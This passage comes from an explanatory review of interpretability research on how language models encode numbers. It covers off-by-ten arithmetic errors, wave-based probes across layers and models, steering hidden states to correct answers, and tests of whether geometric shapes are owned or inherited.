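GPT-J behaves similarly. Among its wrong numerical answers to two-number sums, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, which counts against Kantamneni and Tegmark's initial suspicion that the model was failing to carry. They found that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. This places the fault in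 the step that turns the model's representation of the answer into a token. Digit-based errors can therefore arise at the output even if the model's input vectors place 57 close to 58.

Models with different number codes also make different errors. The GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from a random start had no short waves and was often off by 1. Pretrained models with those waves tend to be off by multiples of 10. When the prompt included four worked examples, such errors made up 93% of GPT-J's mistakes and 73% of Phi-2's. Counting how often a model is off by 1 or by a multiple of 10 is therefore a quick first check on what a plot seems to show, provided that the model makes enough mistakes.

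### The same waves across layers and models

Most of these experiments used short arithmetic prompts and examined one layer at a time. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the code stays the same in other kinds of text and across layers. They took numbers from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and trained wave-based probes at every layer of six models. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases on numbers missing from the training data.

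A probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model also worked on most of its other layers, though not on the first or last, partly because each layer only adds to the previous vector. The type of text mattered more than the layer. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, although those trained on ordinary text worked on both. A number code found with "57 + 12 =" may therefore describe little beyond the model's behaviour with such prompts.

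The team compared the strongest frequencies in different models' embeddings and found that every pair of models shared the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but agreement was much lower for random words. They left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their evidence for a universal code does not cover OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

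They then tried to correct the models' wrong answers. For each possible result, they built a vector that their probe decoded as that number. When a model was about to make a mistake, they mixed its hidden state with the vector for the right answer. With the best mixture for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The later layers can evidently use a number encoded this way. But the researchers supplied the correct answer, so the experiment does not show that the models normally compute their results this way.

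### Which quantity a shape belongs to

A probe can find a shape for one quantity when the model actually represents a different, related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the answer's last digit, 1. If a model arranges the products of last digits on a surface, a probe for the answer's last digit will find a shape too, even if the model has no separate representation of that digit.

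Kumar and colleagues (November 2026) tested for this when they fitted shapes to hidden states at the equals sign. They examined 108 quantities, such as operands, digits, carries and partial products, in additions and multiplications. For each quantity, they checked whether a probe could find it, which shape it formed, whether the shape remained after they removed related quantities, and whether the output depended on the shape.

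With unaltered hidden states, 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the first check, meaning that the quantity was readable. Operands and sums mostly formed the helix of changing radius, which the team calls a ribbon, while last digits often fitted a torus better. This agrees with the arithmetic, because a sum from 0 to 198 has an overall size as well as a last digit, but a last digit has no larger size to represent.

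The third check was much harder to pass. The team removed the directions associated with related quantities and measured whether the evidence for the shape became stronger or weaker. It became stronger in only 19% of 1,330 cases. The team calls these shapes "owned" and the rest "inherited". The shapes for carries and answer digits were never owned, while those for operands, column sums and totals sometimes were. The result depends on which related quantities the team listed. The rule is also strict, because if the model represents a quantity as the sum of two others, its shape counts as inherited even if the model uses that quantity.

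For the final check, they removed the directions in which each shape lay. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 points when they removed everything the probe had found. The output clearly depended on the shape in 41% of the owned cases and 42% of the inherited ones, so ownership did not predict use. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four checks. The team regards that count as conservative, and many of the cases overlap because the same quantity appears at several layers. The study also covers only problems the models solved correctly, with one prompt and one token position.

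Even those 46 cases do not show that a model uses the closeness of 57 and 58. Kumar and colleagues removed shapes or replaced them with those from another problem, but they never moved a hidden state a short distance along a shape. A direct test would move the state for 57 one step along the ribbon and check whether the model then answers as if the number were 58. The experiment on Qwen3-4B came closer, because it pushed hidden states along a strand and changed the predicted digit, but it moved them between carries and not between consecutive numbers.
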